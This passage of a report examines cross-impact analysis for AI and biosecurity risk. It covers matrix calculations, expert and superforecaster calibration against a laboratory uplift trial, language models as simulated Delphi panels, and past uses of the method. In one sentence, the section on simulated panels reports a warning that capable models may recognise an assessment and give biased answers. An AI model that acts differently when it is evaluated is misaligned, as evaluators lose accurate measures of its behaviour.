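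In the revised example, restricting AI has a direct effect of +1 on laboratories, pushing them towards vetting. It also makes incidents rarer (+2), and rare incidents push laboratories away from vetting (−1). The indirect effect through this chain is 2 × (−1) = −2, which outweighs the direct one. A policymaker who looked only at the cell from AI to laboratories could therefore expect more vetting when the overall effect is less.

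Before the calculation, the analyst usually has to multiply all the scores by a small factor to stop the effects from growing each time they go round a loop. This doesn't change which scenarios are consistent, but it weakens long chains more than short ones. With a factor of 0.7, the direct effect on vetting is +0.7 and the indirect effect is −0.98, so restricting AI makes vetting less likely to hold. With a factor of 0.4, they are +0.4 and −0.32, so restricting AI makes vetting more likely to hold. Longer loops change the size of the total but not its sign. The paper found that the main rankings for its own energy matrix held over a wide range of factors, but here the conclusion reverses between two factors that are both within the equivalent range.

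The method also estimates resistance to change by calculating the steady push needed to move from one consistent scenario to another. In the energy matrix, moving from a net-zero scenario to an intermediate one takes a push of 4.22, while the reverse takes 4.82. Counting the descriptors that differ would give the same distance in both directions. A similar comparison could help a government see whether a well-regulated scenario is easier to leave than to return to.

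These figures have no physical units, and they depend on how long the push acts. They are least reliable for large changes, because the calculation assumes small movements around the starting scenario. The method also requires a consistent starting scenario, so it cannot analyse the original example, where the danger keeps returning.

The same calculation gives the order in which descriptors respond to a shock. Standard succession can't do this reliably because it switches all the failed descriptors at once, as if laws, prices and buildings changed at the same speed. The calculation doesn't give dates, so the paper suggests asking the experts how long the fastest descriptor would take to respond and using their answer to set the time scale. The dates would then also depend on expert judgement.

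## How well experts, forecasters and language models judge the entries

A cross-impact matrix is only as accurate as the judgements in it, whether its cells hold probabilities or scores. Researchers have compared some judgements of this kind with actual results for laboratory skills, AI test scores and ordinary news events, but not for epidemics. The comparisons are therefore much more informative about some cells than others.

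### Coherent and wrong

People easily confuse coherence with calibration because both sound like accuracy. In a hypothetical example, two experts forecast the coming year for 1,000 laboratories.

| | First expert | Second expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory buys a robot | 40% | 12% | 10% |
| It has an accident if it buys one | 30% | 9% | 10% |
| It has an accident if it does not | 10% | 2% | 2.2% |
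| It has an accident, overall | 18% | 4% | 3% |

The first expert's figures are consistent with each other, but every one is at least three times too high. The second expert's first three figures imply an overall accident rate of 2.8 per cent, while the fourth gives it as 4 per cent. Even so, every one of the second expert's figures is closer to the true value than the first expert's. An analyst who checked only whether the figures were consistent would accept the first expert's answers and ask the second expert to revise.

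Coherence weighting quantifies that check by measuring how far each expert's answers are from the nearest coherent set, then gives the more consistent experts more weight in the average. This is sensible if contradictions are a sign of carelessness, but in the example it would move the average towards the worse forecaster. It also cannot detect an error that all the experts share.

### What an outcome can score

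Nobody can score a forecast of B given A unless A happens. If no trial finds the uplift that event A describes, nobody will learn whether 0.7 per cent was a good estimate of the epidemic risk given A. The multiplier is even harder to check, because it compares a world with A to a world without it, and we can observe only one of them for a one-off event.

A second problem is that forecasts of rare events take many years to test. If one forecaster gives an epidemic a 0.3 per cent chance each year and another gives it 1.5 per cent, a year without an epidemic favours the lower forecast by a factor of 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. The lower forecast would be 20 times better supported only after roughly 250 such years in a row. A forecaster who always gave a zero chance would have the best score until the first epidemic.

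The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts that 169 participants made in 2022, using the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks, so an analyst can't use it to decide whose estimate of a catastrophe to trust.

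*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty, following a workshop with 22 experts. Validating a risk model requires comparing it with outcomes, but these models are meant to prevent those outcomes. The paper suggests, among other things, checking parts of a model against randomised trials. The Active Site trial is unusually useful for this because people could observe both sides of a comparison.

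### What forecasters expected from the trial

Before the trial's results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete the three core tasks. The median forecast was 12 per cent for the internet-only group and 27 per cent for the group with AI. The last column of the table shows each forecast for the AI group divided by the forecast for the internet-only group.

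| Respondents | Number | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other two | Between the other two | – |
| Virology experts | 17 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All | 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| **Trial result** | | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

Virologists, who had the most laboratory knowledge, made the worst forecasts of the success rates, possibly because they no longer remember how hard the work was to learn. The groups were small, though, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in the forecasts for the AI group, where virologists predicted 40 per cent and everyone else predicted 20 per cent (P = 0.065). When the researchers resampled the data, the order of the three groups held in more than 75 per cent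 of the samples. That is some evidence for preferring superforecasters on this kind of question, but it comes from one trial.

The trial was also too small to measure the forecasts' errors precisely. A standard calculation from the counts gives a range of about 2 to 15 per cent for the internet group's true success rate and about 1 to 13 per cent for the AI group's. The median forecast of 12 per cent for the internet group could therefore have been right, but the forecast of 27 per cent for the AI group was clearly too high.

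Hong and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of success rates, and every ratio in the table falls inside it. The virologists, who did worst on the success rates themselves, implied the ratio nearest to the one observed. The ratio is the multiplier in a cross-impact matrix and matters more there than the rates, but the interval is too wide to show which group judged it best.

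The novices may have misjudged AI too. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping. Interviews with people who have never used a tool for a task are probably a poor basis for estimating its uplift.

Forecasts of outbreak risk were closer together after respondents learned the trial's results, but respondents had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so some may have just been following the group. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18 per cent before the results and 0.10 per cent afterwards. The full panel's initial median was 0.3 per cent, a small difference from 0.18 per cent given how widely individual forecasts varied.

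The panel's answers also seem inconsistent. At the start, the median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3 per cent. When the forecasters supposed the fivefold uplift behind event A, with 25 per cent succeeding with AI, their median risk rose to 0.7 per cent. That success rate is close to what they had already expected for 2025, so it should not have more than doubled the risk. The relative uplift was larger than they had forecast, and medians can conflict when individuals' answers do not. Even so, the mismatch is a reason to suspect that the entry of 2.3 from A to B is too high.

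### Too slow on tests, too high on people

Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would improve. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI later achieved on four measures, and experts in the field gave 24.6 per cent. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and also found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

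In biology tests too, an AI model matched a top team of virologists years before most experts expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The model, OpenAI's o3, outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to the METR commentary.

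Forecasters expected AI to pass tests later than it did and to help novices in the laboratory more than it measurably did. The first error makes the matrix's initial probability of an AI capability too low, and the second makes its estimate of that capability's effect too high. The two errors could partly cancel by luck in a calculation that multiplies these values, but a policy run that changed only one value would still give a wrong answer.

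People don't always get the full benefit of a model's skill. Zhang found that novices with AI beat the expert baseline on several computer-based biology tests, but often did worse than the AI models did alone. People lost more of that benefit in the laboratory, partly because of the bad advice that Rodriguez and colleagues traced. Newer models give less bad advice, so analysts shouldn't correct for the 2025 error by lowering every uplift forecast.

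Forecasters in the tournament were too optimistic about two physical technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Two climate technologies are weak evidence about laboratory robots or DNA synthesisers, but they give an analyst who has corrected the software rows upwards a reason not to assume that the hardware rows need the same correction.

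### A condition that came true

The condition for the July 2025 study's forecast has since been met, so the table compares that forecast with the later panel's. This is a rare chance to see whether a conditional forecast changes once its condition is met.

| | July 2025 study | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents behind the figure | 46 experts | 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts |
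| AI matches a top virology team | Supposed, by early 2026 | True since April 2025 |
| Event in 2028 | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
| Median | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Two of the differences make the drop more surprising. The later event is broader, so it should be more likely. AI also met the condition earlier than the first panel had supposed, which left more time for the capability to spread before 2028. The mix of respondents doesn't obviously explain the drop, since superforecasters in the first study gave answers similar to the experts'.

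But the two panels were still made up of different people, and opinions on this risk vary enormously. The later panel's upper quartile was 1 per cent, so at least three quarters of its members gave a figure below the first panel's conditional median. The later panel may have been less worried from the start. Both panels gave 0.3 per cent as their unconditional forecast, which is slight evidence against this, although it could be a coincidence.

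Part of the explanation may be that the question draws attention to the test. When experts are asked to suppose that AI has passed a test, that is the only new fact they are given, so it is natural to think it must matter. Once AI has actually passed, the result is one fact among many, and people may also have noticed that no epidemic followed. If so, questions that begin with "suppose" tend to produce multipliers that are too large. The comparison can't separate this effect from the effect of changing the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute could separate them by asking the original 46 experts for their current estimate and whether they know that AI has passed.

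The condition has occurred, so the conditional forecast can be scored after 2028 ends. But if there is no epidemic, which both panels thought by far the most likely outcome, forecasts of 0.3 and 1.5 per cent will get nearly the same score, so the result will not settle which was better.

### Turning a question round

Another common mistake is to confuse P(A|B) with P(B|A), which psychologists call the inverse fallacy. The two sound alike but can be very different. For example, most people who plan an attack in 2028 may well consult an AI model, but hardly any users of AI models will plan an attack.

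In the small matrix, suppose A has a 10 per cent chance, B has a 0.3 per cent chance overall, and B has a 0.7 per cent chance if A occurs. The chance of A given B is then 0.10 × 0.7/0.3, or about 23 per cent. An expert who mistakenly gave the chance of A given B would enter 23 per cent instead of 0.7 per cent. The coherence limits discussed earlier would catch this error, because P(B|A) can't exceed 3 per cent here. They don't catch it when both events are common. If A has a 40 per cent chance, B has a 50 per cent chance and P(B|A) is 60 per cent, then P(A|B) is 48 per cent, which the limits would also allow in the cell for P(B|A).

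The reversed figure would turn a positive influence into a slightly negative one, since 48 is below B's starting chance of 50. Asking for counts makes it harder to lose track of which event is given: "Imagine 1,000 futures in which A has happened. In how many does B follow?" It also helps to ask about the reverse cell at a different point in the session, then show the expert the two joint probabilities side by side.

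### Language models as forecasters

Experts need a lot of time to fill in a matrix, which makes language models an appealing alternative, and the models now do well on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The comparison is a little uncertain because the superforecasters last made forecasts for it in 2024.

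Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on a newer contest that used fresh human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap easily explained by chance (P = 0.935). The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome, so a gap of 0.26 is tiny. It was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

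These contests mostly ask whether something will happen by a certain date, such as whether a company will file for a stock market listing. Almost every entry in a matrix is a conditional forecast, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts first among the things that AI forecasters have yet to show they can do.

### Simulated panels

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested language models as a Delphi panel. They gave one model five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona made an estimate and gave its reasons. The model, acting as mediator, summarised the answers anonymously, and the personas then revised their estimates.

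The risks of interest have no known answers, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on a question that does. They took three published tests of how well AI agents find and exploit software flaws, hid one agent's success rate, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' rates. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, and their estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Guessing the other agents' average rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

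The correlations somewhat overstate the panels' skill. On one test, much of the 0.97 came from knowing that some types of task are easier than others, and within a single type the correlation was about 0.71. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and tests, the correlations on the other two tests fell below zero. This is reassuring in that it means the panels used the evidence, but it also means they did well on a question where they were given 19 or more closely comparable results. The cell linking unreviewed robotic laboratories to an epidemic has none.

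Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, by Murray and colleagues, two human panels had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help could develop working malware. The first human panel's estimates differed by an average of 5 percentage points from the GPT-5.1 panel's, 12.8 from the Claude panel's and 16.6 from the second human panel's. Because the human panels disagreed that much, agreement with them is a weak test of the models.

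The simulated panels' estimates were close to the human panels' near known baselines but diverged from them in longer extrapolations. For sea-level rise from melting ice by 2050 under high warming, both models gave about 65 millimetres, compared with a human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Estimating the risk of rare catastrophes requires the same sort of extrapolation, which is where the panels did worst.

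In a ransomware study, the briefing said that 30 per cent of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. The question was about the loss among victims who pay, but four of the five personas in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the written reasons, then reworded the question and ran it again, which largely removed the gap. Doing this with a human panel would have meant calling everyone back, so the ability to rerun a question is probably the best argument for simulated panels.

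### Five personas, one opinion

The personas disagreed much less than five real experts would. In the ransomware study, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of persona. Different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after the mediator's summary, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points and then 4.4.

Averaging removes errors only when they are at least partly independent. If the errors of *k* panelists have a pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates is about as accurate as averaging those of *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent panelists. With five personas and a hypothetical correlation of 0.9, that is 1.1 panelists. The five estimates would be close together, and an analyst could mistake this for agreement among independent sources. The ranges the personas gave as plausible contained the true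 value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the test.

Adding more models doesn't always help. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals and did far worse than the ten best bots. Metaculus, which runs the contest, had found in the spring that performance began to decline once a team had about ten bots.

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* used a single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to play five experts on Germany's energy transition and fill a whole CIB matrix. With 15 descriptors of three states each, the matrix has 1,890 scores, which would take a human panel 63 hours at two minutes a score. The simulated experts were instructed to argue and not to agree too quickly, but they had to settle on one score for each cell. The full transcripts run to more than 250,000 words and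 let readers look up the argument behind any score, which few human workshops allow.

The same model rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5, and the program used those ratings to set how much the score varied between runs. If the personas share an error, it won't show up in the ratings, and the spread of scenarios will be too narrow. The paper doesn't compare the matrix with one from human experts. It mentions that a different model could play each expert, and Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest this would be an improvement.

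Using AI to judge the risks of AI raises a further worry, which Jackson and colleagues call circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that is under assessment. A model that underrates what AI can do for a novice would repeat that error in every cell of that row. They also warn that more capable models may recognise an assessment and give biased answers. They do not rule out simulated experts, because few people know both AI and the relevant science, but they want human experts to oversee the work.

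### Rules for asking

The evidence supports some fairly specific advice for anyone about to fill a matrix.

1. After asking for the chance of B with A and without A, ask each expert what else they imagined changing along with A.

2. Use different people for different entries. AI specialists have been better than superforecasters on when AI will pass a test, while superforecasters may be better on how novices will perform. Biologists are still needed to say which steps matter.

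3. Include some events that will be settled within a year or two, even if they matter little to the final risk. A repeat of the Active Site trial would be ideal, because it would score forecasts for both groups.

4. Keep the first answers, from before the experts see each other's. Later agreement may be a sign of learning or of conformity, and only the first round shows how much they really disagreed.

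5. Write down the assumption behind each important entry and the news that would overturn it, such as a new trial or a much better model. When a supposed condition comes true, go back to the same people and ask again.

6. Run simulated panels on several different models and report the differences between models, not between personas. Their best use at present is to test the questionnaire before the human experts see it, since a question that misleads four personas out of five may well mislead people too.

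## Where the method has been used and what came of it

Following these rules would make the entries in a matrix more trustworthy, but it would not show that the matrix improves on the forecasts that went into it. The best evidence would be a test that recorded experts' probabilities in advance, scored them against what happened, and found that the same experts did better with a matrix than without one. Weaker evidence would be an analysis that exposed a gap in other people's scenarios or changed a decision, though a changed decision can be a worse one. Many published uses show only that someone filled in a matrix and ran it.

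### Forecasts from the early years

In his history of the method, Gordon writes that the trial of the program he and Hayward wrote in 1968 showed that a computer could do the calculations. He does not report how the program's probabilities compared with what happened.

In the 1970s, the CIA tried cross-impact analysis on a live political crisis in Rhodesia, where a white minority under Ian Smith governed a black majority. Richards Heuer, who ran the division responsible, reports in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs* (1978) that forecasting events there was the division's first test of the method. The division grew out of small teams the agency had set up in 1973 to test unfamiliar ways of analysing politics.

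Rhodesia was a good test case because its future became clear within a few years. In 1976, after negotiations with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Smith announced that he would accept majority rule within two years. The transition came only after later talks at Lancaster House in London (Mnookin and Green, 2016). "Smith accepts majority rule" and "a black majority government takes office" would have made two well-defined, strongly linked events. Frank Moritz of the CIA presented the study in March 1977, after the first event but before the second, and it later became a chapter in Heuer's *Quantitative Approaches To Political Intelligence* (1979).

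Heuer gives no score for the Rhodesian forecasts. He writes that the technique was "very well received by the country analysts" and showed considerable promise. He judged the division by whether it had survived a reorganisation, how widely its reports circulated and, above all, whether other analysts changed how they worked. He called its success on that last measure modest. Analysts who had been sceptical or even hostile usually decided afterwards that a project had been worth doing. This is evidence that they valued the exercise, but not that its forecasts were accurate.

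The division ran a stricter test on a model of political violence. Experts updated the inputs for Thailand, Argentina and Ethiopia every month for six months, and the division checked whether the model could predict changes. Heuer reports mixed results and says the model needed considerable rebuilding. This is disappointing, but more informative than the warm reception for the Rhodesian study.

Gordon lists several later applications. The two French studies belong to the tradition of SMIC, the method that adjusts experts' answers until they are consistent with the rules of probability.

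| Study | Subject | Result that Gordon reports |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Airport Authority, 1974 | Events that could affect air traffic at Paris between 1974 and 1990 | None |
| French study of nuclear power, 1977 | The future of nuclear power | None |
| Experiment in Geneva, 1990 | Business conditions for European carmakers towards 2000 | Panellists quickly came to understand some important issues |
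| Canadian softwood lumber, 1991 | Three investment strategies under six sets of conditions | Advice to invest in both processing and new products |

Gordon wrote four years after the period covered by the airport study ended, yet he gives neither its forecasts nor the traffic figures. The lumber study comes closest to influencing a decision, but its advice changed one only if a company followed it and would otherwise have acted differently, and Gordon does not say that this happened. The study also relied on a simulation of the North American lumber market, so even a good outcome would not show how much the cross-impacts contributed.

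### A gap in the climate scenarios

The best candidate for a success comes from climate research. In 2000 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published a set of emissions scenarios that researchers used for years. The scenarios were based on four main storylines about population, wealth, technology and energy, which the IPCC presented as equally plausible. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) tested the storylines with the scoring method, cross-impact balances (CIB). They found that the four varied widely in internal consistency and that the set underrepresented one type of highly carbon-intensive future.

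At an earlier stage of the work, Schweizer found that some of the IPCC's scenarios described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable periods of transition (*Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*). Futures with very high carbon emissions, possibly above anything in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent, and they remained so when the judgements in the matrix were changed. Many scenario studies omit this check.

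Schweizer also says the analysis anticipated observations of global emissions running at the top of the IPCC's range. But the three papers Schweizer cites for those observations appeared between 2006 and 2008, before Schweizer finished the dissertation in May 2010, so the analysis agreed with something researchers already knew. An analyst who has read that emissions are unexpectedly high may also unintentionally score the influences a little differently.

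Later events do not settle the matter either. Growth in global carbon dioxide emissions slowed in the 2010s, and many climate researchers came to doubt that the world would burn as much coal as the most carbon-intensive scenarios assume. But Schweizer and Kriegler had said that a kind of future was missing from the set, not that it would happen, so neither the fast growth of the 2000s nor the later slowdown shows whether they were right.

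A missing scenario can be worth finding even if it never comes true. An engineer designing a sea wall, for example, needs to know about a high-emissions future with only a 5 per cent chance. By that standard the study was useful, because it pointed to a specific omission that the scenario makers could correct.

One reason to be careful about how much credit the matrix deserves is its treatment of policy. Schweizer recommended making energy and emissions policies explicit factors in future work. If a matrix doesn't separately represent how governments react to warming, a carbon-intensive future may look more stable than it would be. Policy clearly mattered to the results, since strengthening the assumed influence of global environmental policy made the IPCC's lowest-emission scenarios much more consistent.

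The other reason is that Schweizer got a similar benefit without a matrix. A companion study examined how high or low American electricity demand could be in 2050 by collecting reasons for each extreme. For example, widespread use of plug-in hybrid cars could add about 40 per cent to a projection from past trends, while greater efficiency could cut expected demand by about 40 per cent. The resulting range was much wider than in official projections. Some of the value of CIB may therefore come from making people write down their assumptions, which they could do with less work without a matrix.

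It is harder to tell whether the finding changed any decisions. Schweizer noted that the IPCC was then preparing new scenarios and that experiments with CIB might follow. Researchers later applied CIB to the design of the successor scenarios, so the method gained some acceptance in the field, but that is not evidence that the new scenarios were better than they would have been without it.

The same approach could work for AI. An analyst could take a published set of AI scenarios, describe each using a few descriptors, and look for consistent combinations that the set leaves out. The analyst would need no probabilities, and the people who wrote the scenarios could say whether they had overlooked the missing combination or rejected it.

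### Eleven futures out of four million

*Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious recent use of CIB. It examines how crises in different systems around the world make each other worse. Schweizer is one of its eight authors. The model is a later version of the Cascade Institute's work on global crises and has 11 descriptors, such as the economy, conflict, health and information technology, with 45 states between them. After 18 months of preparation, the team itself supplied more than 1,800 judgements about how these states would influence each other in 2040.

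The 45 states can combine in 4.05 million ways, of which 11 are consistent. Homer-Dixon and colleagues sort the 11 into three groups.

| Group | What the world is like | Consistent scenarios | Starting combinations that lead there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiberal Decline | Poverty, inequality, authoritarian government and violence | 9 | More than 3 million |
| Mad Max | Social, economic and environmental collapse | 1 | About 540,000 |
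| Hope | Strong democracy, guided growth and relative equality | 1 | About 10,000 |

Homer-Dixon and colleagues argue that the consistent scenarios are the world's most probable futures because they are stable and would persist. But a consistent scenario can still be unlikely, and fifteen years may be too short for energy systems and governments to settle into any stable state.

The numbers in the last column are attractor weights, which count every starting combination equally, so they don't fill the gap. Only about one combination in 400 leads to Hope, yet Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe all three groups as probable outcomes. Hope is very improbable if the weights measure probability, and if they don't, the very large weight for Illiberal Decline is no reason to expect decline. It would be more useful to start from the present state of the world, which the team has already placed on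 its chart of wellbeing, vary it within the range of uncertainty, and report how often each group of futures results.

The count of 11 is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. Two of the largest Illiberal Decline scenarios are identical except that one has warming of 2.5 to 4 degrees by 2100 and the other has more than 4. Both can be consistent only if the other ten descriptors support the two levels of warming equally. Another pair of scenarios has the same kind of tie. All four assume continued dependence on fossil fuels, so moving one point in that row from the lower level of warming to the higher would make two of them inconsistent. Those two attract about 1.6 million starting combinations, most of which would probably move to the nearly identical scenarios that remained. The general picture of decline might well survive, but the exact number of scenarios doesn't mean much.

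In most CIB studies a larger score means a stronger influence, but here it means greater confidence that the influence exists. When the program adds the scores, two slight but well-established influences can therefore outweigh a huge one that the team is unsure about. A zero can mean that there is no influence, that opposing influences cancel out, or that nobody could judge the influence. This last use of zero is a serious problem for AI. For instance, nobody knows whether AI raises or lowers harm from general-purpose robots, and this rule would treat that uncertainty as no effect.

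Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge many of the model's limits, including that it is extremely coarse and that their values inevitably affect their judgements. They argue mainly that careful construction should keep errors in the scores generally unbiased, so that they tend to cancel out. That would be reasonable if the errors were independent, but one team supplied every score. If its members are all somewhat too gloomy about democracy, this will skew hundreds of scores in the same direction. The team plans to publish the matrix with reasons for each score, so that other people can enter their own. Having an independent group fill in the matrix without seeing the original scores would test whether the three groups of futures depend on who did the scoring.

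The model includes AI only as part of information technology, whose three states are limited, managed and unmanaged rollout. The four Illiberal Decline scenarios with the ties all have unmanaged rollout, and Mad Max has limited rollout, presumably because a collapsed economy can't support more. These pairings reflect the team's view of how technology governance relates to the condition of the world, but they do not distinguish an AI model from a social network, or a weak AI model from one that can coach a novice through laboratory work.

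The model is no more specific about the other technologies. Its health descriptor measures the total burden of disease, with no separate state for a human-caused epidemic, and the model has no descriptor for robotics or manufacturing. An analyst working on AI and biology could use one of its scenarios as background, such as a world where international cooperation has broken down, but could not get a score from it for the link between AI and an epidemic.

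### A study of AI that measured no interactions

Koessler and Schuett cite one application of cross-impact analysis to AI. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) broke the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress and the strength of international governance, with 47 possible conditions. Respondents rated the impact of each condition in 42 completed surveys and its likelihood in 79. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey combined the conditions into four scenarios.

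Despite the citation, Kilian and colleagues describe their approach as morphological analysis, which builds scenarios by combining one condition from each dimension. More importantly, they told respondents to rate each condition independently, so the survey contains no judgements about how one condition affects another, such as how likely an arms race would be if AI reached human level.

Kilian and colleagues averaged the separate ratings to get a value for each pair. For example, they rated the likelihood of human-level AI at 0.51 and that of a competitive race towards advanced AI at 0.55, which gave the pair a value of 0.53. This can't be the chance that both happen, because with separate probabilities of 0.51 and 0.55 that chance must lie between 0.06 and 0.51, depending on how the two are linked. Averaging two different probabilities always overstates the chance of both, since that chance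 can't exceed the smaller probability.

The ratings are not strictly probabilities, because those for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 1. Respondents rated the likelihood of advanced AI arriving within 20 years at 0.42, in 20 to 40 years at 0.66, and later than that at 0.43, for a total of 1.51.

The study reports correlations between ratings, some above 0.9, and Kilian and colleagues suggest that a change in one condition could influence another. Correlated ratings are weak evidence of that. A pessimist might give high ratings to both an arms race and a loss of control over AI, while an optimist gives low ratings to both. The ratings would then correlate even if every respondent thought the two were unrelated.

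The scenarios have the same weakness. A clustering program grouped pairs with similar scores, and Kilian and colleagues then assigned conditions to the four groups. The most dangerous scenario, called Emergence, combines very fast progress, an arms race, AI that seeks power, and arrival within 20 years. All of these had high impact ratings, between 0.78 and 0.88. They may well belong together in reality, but their similar ratings would have tended to put them in the same group even if they did not.

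The survey did not ask respondents how each condition affects every condition in the other dimensions, probably because that would have required about 2,000 answers from each person, or some 67 hours at two minutes an answer. Judging those effects is the defining step of cross-impact analysis, so the study is not an example of the method working for AI. It is still a useful record of what people interested in AI risk thought in 2022.

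### The test that would settle it

Reviewers have pointed out the lack of validation for decades. In 1979 Schindler wrote that a final judgement on the technique's usefulness would have to wait for data from experiments or real applications. His own demonstration used an imaginary crisis in South Asia, so it could not provide that data. In 2023 Koessler and Schuett still found no empirical studies of the method's accuracy.

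Cross-impact analysis may not be unusual in lacking evidence that it works. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* introduces a review that found strong evidence for human forecasting and quantitative prediction, but little for foresight methods in general. It describes the missing evidence as a yellow light, not a red one, partly because the field has shown so little interest in testing itself. That seems fair, since an untested method has not failed, but such a method is a poor basis for deciding whether to release an AI model.

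Research on the Delphi technique shows that long-term tests are possible. Koessler and Schuett found one study that compared Delphi forecasts about the American mental health profession with what happened over 30 years. The panel was right about whether 14 of 18 developments would occur. Coin tosses would do that well less than 2 per cent of the time, but chance is easy to beat, and a fairer comparison would be with a forecaster who expected little to change.

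A test of cross-impact analysis should score the probabilities it produces for combinations of events, because these are what the matrix adds. Where a run only returns the experts' initial probabilities, scoring them would test the experts rather than the matrix.

Suppose that two events each have a 50 per cent chance. A forecaster who ignores any link between them gives 25 per cent to each of the four possible outcomes. A matrix with a strong positive link might give 40 per cent to both events happening, 40 per cent to neither happening, and 10 per cent to each event happening alone. (All these figures are invented.)

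| What happens | Probability if the link is ignored | Probability from the matrix | Support for the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 25% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Only the first | 25% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Only the second | 25% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Neither | 25% | 40% | 1.6 |

The last column is the matrix's probability divided by the other forecaster's. Multiplying these ratios across many unrelated pairs of events gives the total support for the matrix over the other forecaster. If the matrix is right about the links, it would typically take about 16 pairs to reach 20 to 1 in its favour. With a much weaker link, where the matrix gives 30 per cent to both events, 30 to neither and 20 to each alone, it would take about 150 pairs.

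A forecasting organisation could find enough pairs of events for a test among ordinary ones that will be decided within a year, such as product launches, new laws and company results. The test should include a third group, experts who estimate the chance of each combination directly. If their estimates are as accurate as the matrix's, the extra work of filling in the cells isn't improving the forecasts.

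The old studies could provide some evidence sooner. The Paris airport and European car studies looked ahead to dates that have long passed, so anyone who still has the original probabilities could score them against what happened. The surviving forecasts would probably make the method look more accurate than it is, because people are more likely to keep the forecasts they are proud of.

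## Other ways of building scenarios and risk models

A company that has to decide this year whether to connect its AI to a robotic laboratory can't wait for such a test, but it can use other methods. They are easiest to compare on one question, which is how AI changes the risk from a robotic laboratory that can handle biology. A full answer would give the risk that the laboratory adds when people have AI help and when they don't.

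### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis lists the main dimensions of a problem and the conditions each could take, forms every combination, and removes those with incompatible conditions. For the laboratory, the dimensions might be who writes the robots' instructions (people or AI), who loads the materials (people or robots) and when staff are present (always, by day or never). That makes 12 combinations. People can't load materials in a laboratory that never has staff, which rules out two and leaves ten to plan for. Experts only have to say whether two conditions can exist together, which is quicker than estimating how far one changes the chance of the other.

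The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method for the five scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025). It cut 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The Centre lists four rules for discarding combinations, but applying all four still leaves 210, so its staff relied mostly on their own judgement to narrow these to about ten storylines.

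A slip in the notation for one of the rules could matter for biology. The Centre says it left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, exist without large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more for policy. But the notation instead describes futures in which such models exist and the guardrails against misuse fail. An analyst who copied it would delete the futures where misuse of a robotic laboratory is most likely.

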